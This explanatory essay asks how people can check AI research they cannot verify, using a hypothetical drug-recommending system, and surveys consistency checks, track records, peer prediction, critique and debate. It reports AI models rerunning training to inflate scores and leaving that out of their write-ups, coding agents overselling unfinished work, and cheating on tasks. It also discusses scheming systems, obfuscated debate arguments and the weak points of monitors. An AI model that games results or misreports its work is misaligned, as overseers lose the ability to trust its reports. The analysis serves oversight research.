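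Even a careful reviewer may miss a problem that lies in what a paper leaves out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on specialised AI chips to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. The researchers knew this was possible because a human team had recently done it in a paper that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after the researchers allowed for how much it slowed training. Fable's method did not improve performance.

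Both models reported better results than these. When they failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance between runs, so the best of many repeats looks like an improvement even if the method does nothing. For example, if the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above the typical run. Both models recognised in their recorded reasoning that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model.

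Fable's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work they relied on. According to Owen and Bye, the write-ups were not directly untrue, so an expert could have checked every sentence and still been misled. The researchers found the problem because they had the records and checked each result. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) similarly reports that reviewers with access to the files behind AI-written papers found three kinds of failure, and that an automated reviewer could not be trusted by itself.

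Overselling is also common in everyday programming, though measured rates vary widely. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) searched records of real sessions for cases in which an AI agent called unfinished work complete, overstated its certainty or concealed errors. It found overselling in 34.7 percent of sessions in a collection called SWE-chat, but in only 5.7 percent of internal sessions at Transluce, an AI research organisation. Claude Opus 5 classified the sessions and people spot-checked the results, so the figures may leave out overselling too subtle for a model to recognise.

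The problem is worse on harder tasks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) found that on programming tasks of more than eight hours, at least 16 percent of apparently successful runs were illegitimate. Newer models tend to cheat less on any given test. Anthropic reported a cheating rate of 37.5 percent on impossible tasks for Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 45 percent for earlier models. But people also give newer models harder work. In November, Hong tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

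### Why AI errors may be harder to find than human errors

Human researchers also repeat experiments until they get a good result by chance, and human reviewers often fail to notice. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains many undetected errors, but they give five reasons, some better supported than others, to expect the errors in AI research to be harder to find.

The best-supported one is that developers train AI systems for human approval. Human scientists want approval too, but nobody trains them for it as explicitly. The experiment by Wen and colleagues shows the effect directly, at least for reviewers in a hurry. Nobody has run a similar experiment with leading scientists and current models, so we can only guess how large the effect would be for ScienceAI's paper.

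AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. In Bowkis and colleagues' example, an AI agent writes a test of whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test might see the name and behave well. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a name, so a reviewer might not check for it. This mistake is easy to fix once someone notices it. Other mistakes may be harder to fix. For example, a model might recognise a test by its writing style, since models can identify who wrote a text from clues too subtle for people. These are good reasons to expect trouble, but they do not show that reviewers miss unfamiliar mistakes more often than familiar ones.

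Shared training could cause AI models to make correlated errors, meaning mistakes that tend to occur together. Human scientists have had different teachers and read different books, but a thousand copies of one model have the same network and training data. If one copy misjudges a kind of evidence, the others probably will too. Models from different companies can also fail in the same way, as Sol and Fable did when both repeated their training runs, though that is a single case. Human scientists share errors too, and nobody yet knows how much more correlated AI models' errors are.

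AI agents also produce more research than people can read. Suppose an agent runs 300 experiments in a week and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each. The review would take 50 hours, and ten minutes was not enough for the researchers in *TASTE* to agree about a proposal. Reviewers under this pressure are likely to miss more. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, is already documented, and Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2012 review of it. Its effect on people reviewing AI research at this scale is still a prediction.

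Finally, AI systems may give arguments that people cannot follow at all, perhaps because the arguments use concepts that humans do not have. Mathematics has already come close to this with the Riemann proof, but a program could check every step. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about safety arguments, and no such program exists for those. They expect the problem to arise with systems much more capable than today's, and there is no direct evidence about it yet. Current models often fail in ways that people can catch, for instance by stating their intentions in their written reasoning.

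### Research that concludes the next AI system is safe

All five reasons apply to research on whether a new AI system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to assess its successor. Agent 0 provides evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. If people wrongly conclude that Agent 1 is safe, an unsafe system will then produce the evidence about Agent 2. People could reach that wrong conclusion without any sabotage, because honest agents could make a mistake in assessing Agent 1 that no reviewer notices.

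Early in such a plan, people would still make the judgements that matter most, such as whether the tests cover enough situations and whether good test results mean good behaviour in use. Later, agents would make more of these judgements and might invent the measures of success. A flaw in one of those measures would affect every later study that used it.

Companies already write assessments of this kind, and outsiders sometimes check them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's August assessment, with access to a private version and a great deal of unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. The two groups of experts had much of the same evidence and agreed about the overall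 risk, but differed about whether a warning sign had appeared.

A shared assumption can also undermine the overall conclusion, as with the ten papers that all relied on one unproven theory, and adding more studies does not necessarily help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten studies look for signs of scheming. Each comes out favourable with probability 0.9 if the system is safe and 0.3 if it is not, and all ten come out favourable. If the studies are independent, the results favour safety by

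(0.9 / 0.3)¹⁰ = 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1.

Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance that all ten studies share a flawed assumption, which makes them come out favourable whether or not the system is safe. They might all assume, for example, that a scheming system would mention its plans in its written reasoning. The chance of ten favourable results is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.381 if the system is safe, and

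0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.050 if it is not.

Dividing one by the other gives about 7.6 to 1. Someone who first thought the system was equally likely to be safe or unsafe should now put the chance that it is unsafe at about 12 percent. Without the possible flaw, that chance would have been less than 0.002 percent.

More studies of the same kind make the evidence weaker. With twenty favourable results out of twenty, the ratio falls to about 3.3 to 1, and with fifty out of fifty it is about 1.1 to 1. A safe system should do badly in about one study in ten, so a long perfect record suggests that the studies cannot detect anything. One unfavourable result among the original ten would actually be reassuring. It would rule out the flaw, and the evidence would then favour safety by about 2,800 to 1. (This is an extreme case, because a real flaw would probably let some unfavourable results through.)

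Testing the assumption would help much more. If researchers could reduce the chance of a shared flaw from 5 percent to 1 percent, the same ten favourable results would favour safety by about 35 to 1. But they can do this only if they know what the assumption is. Bowkis and colleagues point out that groups of studies can depend on each other even when no two of them seem related. The connections can also change suddenly. For instance, if many studies assumed that a system cannot interfere with its own training, they would all become unreliable at once if a new system learned to do so.

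Engineers who certify dangerous equipment face a similar problem, and some draw diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These diagrams only help with the connections that somebody has thought of. Developers could also have an AI agent pick out a few decisive studies, which would leave fewer connections to check, but they would then have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing ways of using AI to help human judges, such as debate or splitting a question into parts, don't deal well with interdependent evidence either.

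If ten studies of ScienceAI's drug shared a false assumption about the liver, doctors would eventually see patients with liver failure and could stop prescribing the drug. Developers may not get a chance to correct a similar mistake with a dangerous AI system.

### Research with measurable results

AI systems do much better when people can measure the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as safety researchers at Anthropic. The agents looked for ways to reduce ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is useful safety research, and nobody had to judge the methods by reading them because people could measure how well they worked.

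*TasteVal* (2026) finds something similar for the choice of experiments. It recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, many from leading companies and universities, and paid them to study the field before they began. At least two people attempted each task, with the same computing budget as the AI systems and the same AI model to write the code. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts at about a thirtieth of the cost. This is compatible with the poor results in *TASTE* because the two measure different things. *TasteVal* scores how well the experiments turn out, whereas *TASTE* asks models to predict which proposals experts will prefer, and the experts themselves often disagree about that.

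Choosing what to study may be a separate skill. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most evidence of rapid progress in automated research comes from narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. That evidence may not show whether ScienceAI has asked the right questions about its drug.

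The results support Carlsmith's proposal to automate testable research first, but Bowkis and colleagues' objection still applies, because somebody has to decide what the measurements mean. A method that lowers a model's score on a deception test may have made the model more honest, or may have taught it to deceive in ways the test does not cover.

Researchers could find out more by testing the reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research whose correct conclusion is known but which an AI system has not seen, and questions that only specialists can answer. They also suggest having one team use AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team uses AI to help find them, which would give a direct estimate of how many errors get through. The estimate would be most reliable for errors that people know how to plant, and might be too low for unfamiliar errors that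 ScienceAI could make.

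## What can consistency, track record and agreement between advisers show?

Toxicologists who cannot tell whether ScienceAI's drug is safe are in the same position as most patients with their doctors. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The philosopher John Hardwig had called a layperson's trust in experts blind. Goldman replied that people who do not share an expert's reasons for a conclusion can still have reasons to think the expert has good ones. He listed five possible sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

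A novice usually cannot check the premises of an expert's argument but can watch how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more. Goldman adds that quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because a well-coached witness can also give them. They are almost no evidence of knowledge in an AI system, because a language model replies quickly and fluently whether or not it knows the subject, and training on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing.

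Credentials are also weaker evidence of ability for AI than for people. A medical exam tests only a sample of what a doctor needs to know, but people who pass it have usually learned much of the rest. A model's skill at one task is a less reliable guide to its skill at others. GPT-6 Astra, for example, excelled at physics calculations, yet its successor was poor at picking the AI safety proposals that experts preferred. So even if ScienceAI passed a chemistry exam, that might be little evidence of how well it judges harms that develop slowly in people.

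An AI adviser's interests matter, as a human expert's do, but they are harder to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Readers can look up who paid for a study, and they can ask whether ScienceAI's developer would profit from the drug. But if ScienceAI has acquired its own objective in training, financial disclosures will not reveal it.

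Track records and agreement between advisers carry over better to AI systems, though both need closer examination. People can also question an AI system thousands of times in separate conversations where it doesn't remember its earlier answers, which they can't do with a human expert. This makes it much easier to find contradictions in its answers.

### Consistency

Suppose ScienceAI estimates a 20 percent chance that the drug damages a patient's liver. In another conversation, it estimates a 30 percent chance that the drug damages the patient's liver and the patient dies. Every patient who suffers liver damage and dies has suffered liver damage, so at least one of these estimates is wrong. Someone with no medical knowledge can spot the contradiction, but the contradiction doesn't show which estimate is wrong.

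Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed using such contradictions to test systems that outperform people. The tester asks questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, whatever those answers are, and checks whether the system's answers are related in that way. Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating the board cannot change who is winning. When they rotated 200,000 such positions, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6 percent of cases, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo for bail decisions on 1,560 suspects. For 78 of them, it refused bail based on the original criminal record but granted it when they made the record worse.

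Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure how badly a set of forecasts conflicts. They use a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which says that forecasts are consistent if and only if no set of bets at those odds guarantees a profit. ScienceAI's two forecasts fail this test. A bettor could buy for $10 a ticket that pays $50 if the patient suffers liver damage, and sell for $15 a ticket that pays $50 if the patient suffers liver damage and dies, which leaves the bettor $5 ahead. If there is no liver damage, the bettor keeps the $5. If there is liver damage, the tickets cancel out if the patient dies, and the bettor gains another $50 if the patient survives. The guaranteed profit is 5 percent of the $100 at stake. This equals the smallest correction that would make the forecasts consistent, since the forecasts of 20 and 30 percent could each move 5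 points to 25 percent.

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the chances of various movements in share prices. The guaranteed profit from betting against a model's answers ranged from 0.2 percent of the stakes for the most coherent model to 20 percent for the least. Even an irrelevant remark, such as that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning, significantly increased the profit from betting against the most coherent model. Results depend heavily on the check used, though. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models did very well on two simple consistency checks.

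Consistency checks can be run before anyone knows the right answer, so they are attractive for harms that might take thirty years to appear. Consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) combined ten checks and found correlations with accuracy between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. They caution that part of this correlation may arise because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

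Correcting contradictions between forecasts has done little by itself to make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of correcting a forecaster built on GPT-5.1. It measured error by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not). Moving the forecasts to a consistent set removed every contradiction but reduced the error by only 2.8 percent. Having a language model without special training reconcile the forecasts also removed every contradiction but increased the error by 4 percent. The paper's own method, which trained a model to read the reasoning behind each forecast, left some contradictions in place but reduced the error by 9.3 percent. Without the reasoning, the reduction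 was only 2.7 percent, so most of the benefit came from looking at why the forecasts differed.

### Why a consistent account can be false

Consistency checks can rule out some combinations of answers, but they can't show which of the remaining combinations is correct. If ScienceAI puts the probability of liver damage at 20 percent and of liver damage with death at 5 percent, it passes. It would also pass with 0.2 percent and 0.05 percent, though at most one of these pairs can be right. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150 percent. The forecasts are absurd, but nobody can make a guaranteed profit from them. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50 percent to every question passes several of their checks.

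A consistent false account could come from a sincere mistake, from imitating human evaluators, or from lying. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks could help detect lies because true answers are easier to keep consistent. This is reasonable if a liar has to invent each answer separately, but a capable system could choose one false story and derive its answers from it.

Asking related questions in separate conversations is a stricter test of consistency, because a model that sees them together can make its answers agree. When Andrews and Sarkar asked their most coherent model all 14 questions about a share at once, the contradictions almost vanished. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes several experiments in which training made models' probabilities more coherent. If developers train ScienceAI on the checks that people later use to judge it, a pass may show only that the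 training worked, even if people ask the questions separately. Improvement on one check may not carry over to others. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, serious contradictions between the two fell from 11 to 3 percent of cases, but contradictions between different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5 to 17 percent.

People can learn more from consistency by linking the answers to something they can measure. If ScienceAI explains that the drug is safe because the body breaks it down within an hour, the drug's level in the blood should fall within an hour, which a laboratory can check in animals. A false explanation may make a false prediction about the blood even if it is perfectly consistent with itself. Even a correct prediction would not show what the drug's breakdown products do over thirty years.

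### Track record

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. He gives the example of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Most people in 2000 had no way of knowing whether it would happen, but anyone in Santa Fe on the day will be able to see. People can therefore check an astronomer's predictions without learning astronomy. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about engines can see that a mechanic's repair worked. An expert who keeps giving the right answer when there are thousands of possible ones is unlikely to be just lucky.

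People could test ScienceAI by asking it to predict the results of drug trials that are still running and sealing the predictions until the trials end. Since so few drugs get through all three phases of human trials, predicting failure every time would be right about 93 percent of the time and would require no knowledge of chemistry. ScienceAI would have to do better than that, preferably by predicting the specific harm that ends a trial.

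Predictions about slow harms take too long to check. Paleka and colleagues published 900 questions about events up to 2028 and tested GPT-4o on them. GPT-4o will be about four years old when the last answers are known. If a harm takes thirty years to appear, the system that predicted it will be obsolete long before it has a track record. Goldman allows novices to extend their trust from a proven expert to the people that expert has trained. This is riskier with AI, because the developer may train the next version of ScienceAI on different data and reward it for different things, so it may not be as reliable as the old version.

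People therefore have to rely on the system's success at easier tasks. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, argues that truth-seeking habits may carry over from questions people can check to questions they cannot. Looking for evidence against its own view, checking sources and admitting uncertainty all help a system get checkable questions right, so training on those questions should encourage these habits. The habits are just as useful on questions nobody can check, and there is no obvious reason why a system would drop them there.

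The objection to relying on a track record is that it never covers the cases that matter, because if people could check ScienceAI's answers about drugs like this one, they would not need its record. A system that reports what it believes can also have the same record as one that reports what its graders would accept. Their answers differ only where the graders are wrong, so the graders cannot mark those answers correctly.

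Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that ScienceAI's good habits carry over to uncheckable questions, in which case it gets 1 percent of them wrong. If the habits do not carry over, it gets 40 percent wrong. The overall chance of a wrong answer is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%.

Testing the system on thousands more checkable questions might show that the 1 percent is really 0.1 percent. That would lower the overall chance only to about 4.1 percent, because a system whose habits do not carry over would have done equally well on those questions.

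Testers can learn more from questions that look uncheckable to the system but whose answers they secretly know, for example from unpublished research. If ScienceAI does as well on these as on questions that look checkable, that is some evidence that it does not behave differently when it expects to be marked. Carlsmith thinks studying behaviour in this way can be extremely powerful, even if people can see little of what happens inside the system, provided they can rule out scheming. A scheming system might perform well in most fields and badly in the few that matter to its plans. The method also needs questions that people can answer, and there may be none that closely resemble the question about the drug.

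### When a second opinion adds evidence

People who doubt ScienceAI could ask another AI system whether the drug is safe. To explain when this helps, Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more from a thousand followers, even if the guru is usually right.

The same point can be put in terms of probability. If advisers A and B both call the drug safe, their combined evidence for safety is

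P(A says safe | safe) / P(A says safe | dangerous)

multiplied by

P(B agrees with A | safe) / P(B agrees with A | dangerous).

Suppose that A calls 90 percent of safe drugs safe, but also 30 percent of dangerous ones. A "safe" verdict from A then favours safety by 3 to 1. If B is equally good and makes its mistakes independently, "safe" verdicts from both favour safety by 9 to 1. But if B goes along with 95 percent of A's "safe" verdicts whether they are right or wrong, the evidence stays at 3 to 1. Goldman points out that B's agreement can add nothing even if B doesn't follow A closely. B could agree with only 40 percent of A's "safe" verdicts, and its agreement would still add nothing if that rate were the same for correct and mistaken ones. If B accepted 95 percent of the correct ones and 60 percent of the mistaken ones, its agreement would raise the evidence to almost 5 to 1.

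Goldman describes two ways a second expert's agreement can add evidence. The second expert might reach the conclusion separately, such as through independent experiments, or might check the first expert's reasons critically enough to have probably caught a bad argument. A second AI system could run its own simulations of the drug or look for flaws in ScienceAI's paper.

Asking the same model again usually reduces only random errors. Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of their forecaster, which reduced its error by 6.6 percent. Andrews and Sarkar's main model gave identical answers in all five runs 95 percent of the time, so averaging them would have changed little. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, which found that polling models does not consistently improve accuracy and can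 amplify misconceptions the models share.

People can estimate how much a second model adds by giving both models questions with known answers and counting how often the second endorses the first's mistakes. This would show whether the second model merely follows the first on such questions, but the two might still share a misconception about the drug.

### Rewarding honest answers without an answer key

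A majority vote rewards advisers for saying what other advisers say. Economists have looked for scoring rules that make it worthwhile for people to give their real opinions even when nobody knows the correct answer. They call this field peer prediction because the rules score each answer by comparing it with other people's answers.

The best-known rule is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how many of the others will give each answer. An answer earns points for being more common than people predicted:

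score = log (actual share / average predicted share).

The average is geometric, and respondents also earn points for predicting the shares accurately. Suppose 40 percent of advisers call the drug dangerous, but the average prediction is 20 percent. Using natural logarithms, "dangerous" scores log (40/20), or about 0.69. "Safe" gets 60 percent of the votes, but the average prediction is 80 percent, so it scores log (60/80), or about −0.29.

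Rewarding answers that are more common than people predicted encourages honesty, because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes a drug is dangerous will usually expect more people to share that belief than someone who thinks it is safe. Believers therefore expect the average prediction to underestimate how common their view is, so reporting it gives them the best chance of a reward. If everyone else answers honestly, nobody can expect to gain by lying.

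*Machine Truth Serum* (2019) describes a related rule that uses the same comparison to pick an answer. The rule selects the surprisingly popular answer even if only a minority gave it, which in the example above would be "dangerous". This can work well when the minority knows something that others have missed. Advisers who know about an obscure effect on the liver may expect most others to overlook it, while those who have never heard of it expect nearly everyone to say "safe".

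Mytsyk and colleagues used Prelec's score to train a language model to resist pressure from users. They sampled a group of answers to each true-or-false question, scored them against one another and rewarded the higher-scoring ones. Training reduced how often the model changed its answer under pressure from 23 to 4 percent and raised its accuracy under pressure from 80 to 93 percent, although it never used the correct answers. Prelec's theory may not explain this success, because two other scoring rules that also reward honesty did not reduce sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the model improved because the score gives more credit to rarer answers.

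Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a different rule. A small model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely adviser B is to give a certain answer, then reads adviser A's answer and estimates again. A scores well if its answer made B's easier to predict:

A's score = log P(B's answer | A's answer) − log P(B's answer).

If A's answer raises the estimate from 10 to 40 percent, A scores log 4, or about 1.39. The idea is that an informative answer helps predict other people's answers, including their mistakes. Someone who has solved a tricky problem, for example, can often guess where others will go wrong.

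Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) to give deceptive answers, then retrained it using these scores. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. In other tests, small models that judged answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger than the expert. This is encouraging for people who must assess systems more capable than themselves. But three of the four models whose answers supplied the scores for retraining were not instructed to deceive, so the one deceptive model was scored alongside mostly honest ones.

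Both methods reward honesty, so advisers who all sincerely believe the same false theory of the liver do best by reporting it. The guarantees for Qiu and colleagues' method also assume either that the advisers and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, or that they are numerous and their beliefs vary. The guarantees cover an adviser who lies alone but not advisers who lie together.

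Mytsyk and colleagues prove that if all respondents agree beforehand on a common rule for answering, they cannot score higher than they would by being honest. They can score just as high, however. If every copy of ScienceAI swapped "safe" and "dangerous" in both its answers and its predictions of the other copies' answers, every score would stay the same. The method also needs some variation in what the copies believe. If they all call the drug safe and predict that the others will too, the answers match the predictions and every score is zero, as it would be if they all called it dangerous and predicted that.

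Comparing ScienceAI with different systems would avoid relying on copies of it, but those systems would need to have relevant information. Suppose only ScienceAI has worked out that the drug slowly turns into a poison. If the other systems' answers don't reflect this, ScienceAI's warning won't help predict them, so Qiu and colleagues' rule won't reward ScienceAI for giving it.

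## Can other AI systems help people check the recommendation?

Besides voting on whether ScienceAI's drug is safe, other AI systems can point people to things that are easy to check. A chemist might read the recipe ten times without noticing that two steps assume different temperatures, but could confirm it in a minute once a model pointed it out. The chemist would then hardly need to trust the model, having seen the mistake directly. Critique, decomposition and debate all try to turn a question that people cannot judge into smaller ones that they can.

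### Critique

In critique, one AI system produces a piece of work, another looks for flaws in it, and a person checks whether the flaws are real. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) gives the example of a language model that writes a code base containing subtle bugs. A second model points to a line and gives an input for which that line does the wrong thing. A programmer who would never have found the bug can then try the input to see whether the bug is real.

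Leike also describes a way to measure whether a critic helps. Researchers plant a subtle flaw in a real answer, show each evaluator either the original or the flawed version, with or without help from a critic, and count how many flaws people find. When he and his colleagues tried critiques on summaries, people who saw the critiques found more flaws, though he called the effect fairly subtle. An audience member pointed out that a critic might recognise a planted flaw because it looks planted, and would then do worse on natural mistakes.

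AI models can already find some mistakes better than experts. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collected long answers to difficult questions in which experts had marked the errors. On flawed answers to medical questions, the best model named the right error 80 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for a clinician working alone. Models and experts both did much worse on flawed arguments that reached the right conclusion. On such arguments about computer programs, the best model found the error 40 percent of the time and the experts 26 percent. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. But the weakness matters for ScienceAI, because its paper might correctly conclude that the drug prevents cancer while giving a bad argument about how the body disposes of the drug.

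Critics also raise false alarms. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that when the AI conference AAAI added AI reviews to its usual human ones, survey respondents valued the AI reviews for catching technical errors that human reviewers had missed, but complained of nitpicking and misreadings. Checking false alarms takes time, but the person who checks them can dismiss them.

It is harder to know what to conclude when the critic finds nothing. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that ScienceAI's paper contains a serious flaw, and that the critic finds 80 percent of such flaws. If it finds none, the chance of a flaw is still

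(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17 percent.

With a critic that finds 99 percent of serious flaws, the chance would be about 1 percent. Tests with planted flaws give a rough estimate of the critic's detection rate.

### Decomposition

People can also break a question into parts. Whether the drug is safe depends on whether each manufacturing step is safe, what the body turns the drug into, and whether any of the resulting substances harms an organ. People split each of these questions into smaller ones until a person can answer them, then combine the answers, step by step, to answer the original question.

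AI systems can help people check the parts, and Leike describes how developers might build this help in levels. The first level contains tasks that people can judge unaided, so developers can train an assistant on them with ordinary human feedback. The second level contains tasks that people can judge with this assistant's help. A code base might belong here if the assistant can find its bugs and people can confirm them. But if proving that a bug exists takes a complicated test, people may need another assistant to find mistakes in the test, and the code base moves up to the third level.

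It is hard to know which level a task is on. An assistant might be better at telling than its trainers, and could then behave well only on the questions they could grade.

Decomposition can also produce more pieces than anyone can read. If every question splits in two, and it takes twenty rounds to reach pieces a person can judge, there are 2²⁰ pieces, or about a million. At one minute each, judging them all would take a person almost nine years of full-time work.

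### A debate about the drug

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, avoids most of this work. Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, who can be a person or a weaker AI system. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. At each round of splitting, the critic attacks only the piece it rates as weakest. In the example above, the debate would follow a single path of twenty steps, and the judge would rule only on the last piece.

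Suppose ScienceAI argues that its drug is safe because the body breaks it down within an hour. The critic replies that one of the breakdown products builds up in the liver. ScienceAI answers that a liver enzyme removes this product, and cites a published experiment in which it did so within a day. The critic objects that the experiment used cells from rats, whose version of the enzyme differs from ours. ScienceAI says the cells were human. The two systems now disagree about a sentence in the paper's methods section, which the judge can look up without understanding the chemistry.

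If the cells came from rats, ScienceAI loses and the judge learns that this argument for safety fails, though the drug may still be safe. If the cells were human, the critic loses. That is evidence of safety only to the extent that the critic would have raised a better objection if there were one. Training encourages the critic to raise its best objection, but it cannot raise one it doesn't know about, so it may lose even when another objection would have won.

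The theoretical case for debate is strong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the 2018 paper proved a judge with limited computing power can use a debate to settle problems far too complex to solve alone. The proof captures the idea that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If a conclusion is false, any valid argument for it must contain at least one false claim. The honest critic points to that claim. The liar has to defend it with smaller claims, at least one of which must also be false, and so on until the falsehood is simple enough for the judge to see. An honest debater doesn't have this problem because all its claims are true.

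There is little direct evidence on whether lies are harder to defend. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their own beliefs, which supports the assumption that they are, but the questions were subjective and had no right answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues found a hint of the opposite. They formed panels from three copies of the same model and instructed some copies to start from a false belief. After watching a debate, the copies discussed it. A copy that alone held the right answer gave it up 26 percent of the time, while a copy that alone held the wrong answer corrected it 18 percent of the time. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed. The copies were acting as judges, and their false beliefs came from instructions,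 so the result may not apply to debaters.

### When neither side can find the flaw

The 2018 proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the false piece of an argument. Real debaters may not be able to, in which case a debater can win with what researchers call an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither side can locate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example that uses a very large number, the product of two secret primes. A quick test can show that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. It divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest critic has run the quick test and knows that at least one of the ten claims is false, but it can't tell which. If exactly one is false, the critic has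 a one-in-ten chance of guessing it, and the dishonest debater then divides that range into ten more. After six rounds, the critic's chance of having guessed right every time is one in a million, so the judge will almost certainly see a critic that insists there is a mistake but can't find it.

ScienceAI could do the same with 10,000 small claims about chemical reactions that together imply the drug is safe. The critic might have good reason to think the conclusion is false, perhaps because similar drugs have harmed animals, and still be unable to say which claim is wrong. This could happen even if ScienceAI had no plan to deceive. Obfuscated arguments arose on their own in debate experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020. One remedy is to make the debater write out the entire argument in a form that people could judge, but this gives up the main advantage of debate, that most of the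 argument can stay unwritten.

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, no longer requires the critic to find the flaw. It works like this:

- The prover, here ScienceAI, divides its claim into a few subclaims.
- The estimator, which takes the critic's place, states how likely each subclaim is to be true and how the subclaims depend on one another.
- The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too low or too high.
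- That subclaim becomes the next claim to divide, until the pieces are small enough for a person to judge.

In the last round, the prover's reward depends on the person's verdict, which counts as 1 for true and 0 for false. If the prover has said that the estimate is too low, it receives

reward = verdict − estimate,

and if it has said too high, it receives the opposite. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

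Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which. The estimator can put 90 percent on each of them and still be certain that they are not all true. If the prover picks one at random and says that 90 percent is too low, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average it receives

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying "too high" also earns the prover zero on average. The prover can gain only if it can locate the flaw better than the estimator can. It also misses a separate reward at the start of the debate, which depends on whether its overall claim agrees with the estimator's overall estimate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover, there is an estimator that can match it at locating the flaw without much more computing power than the prover.

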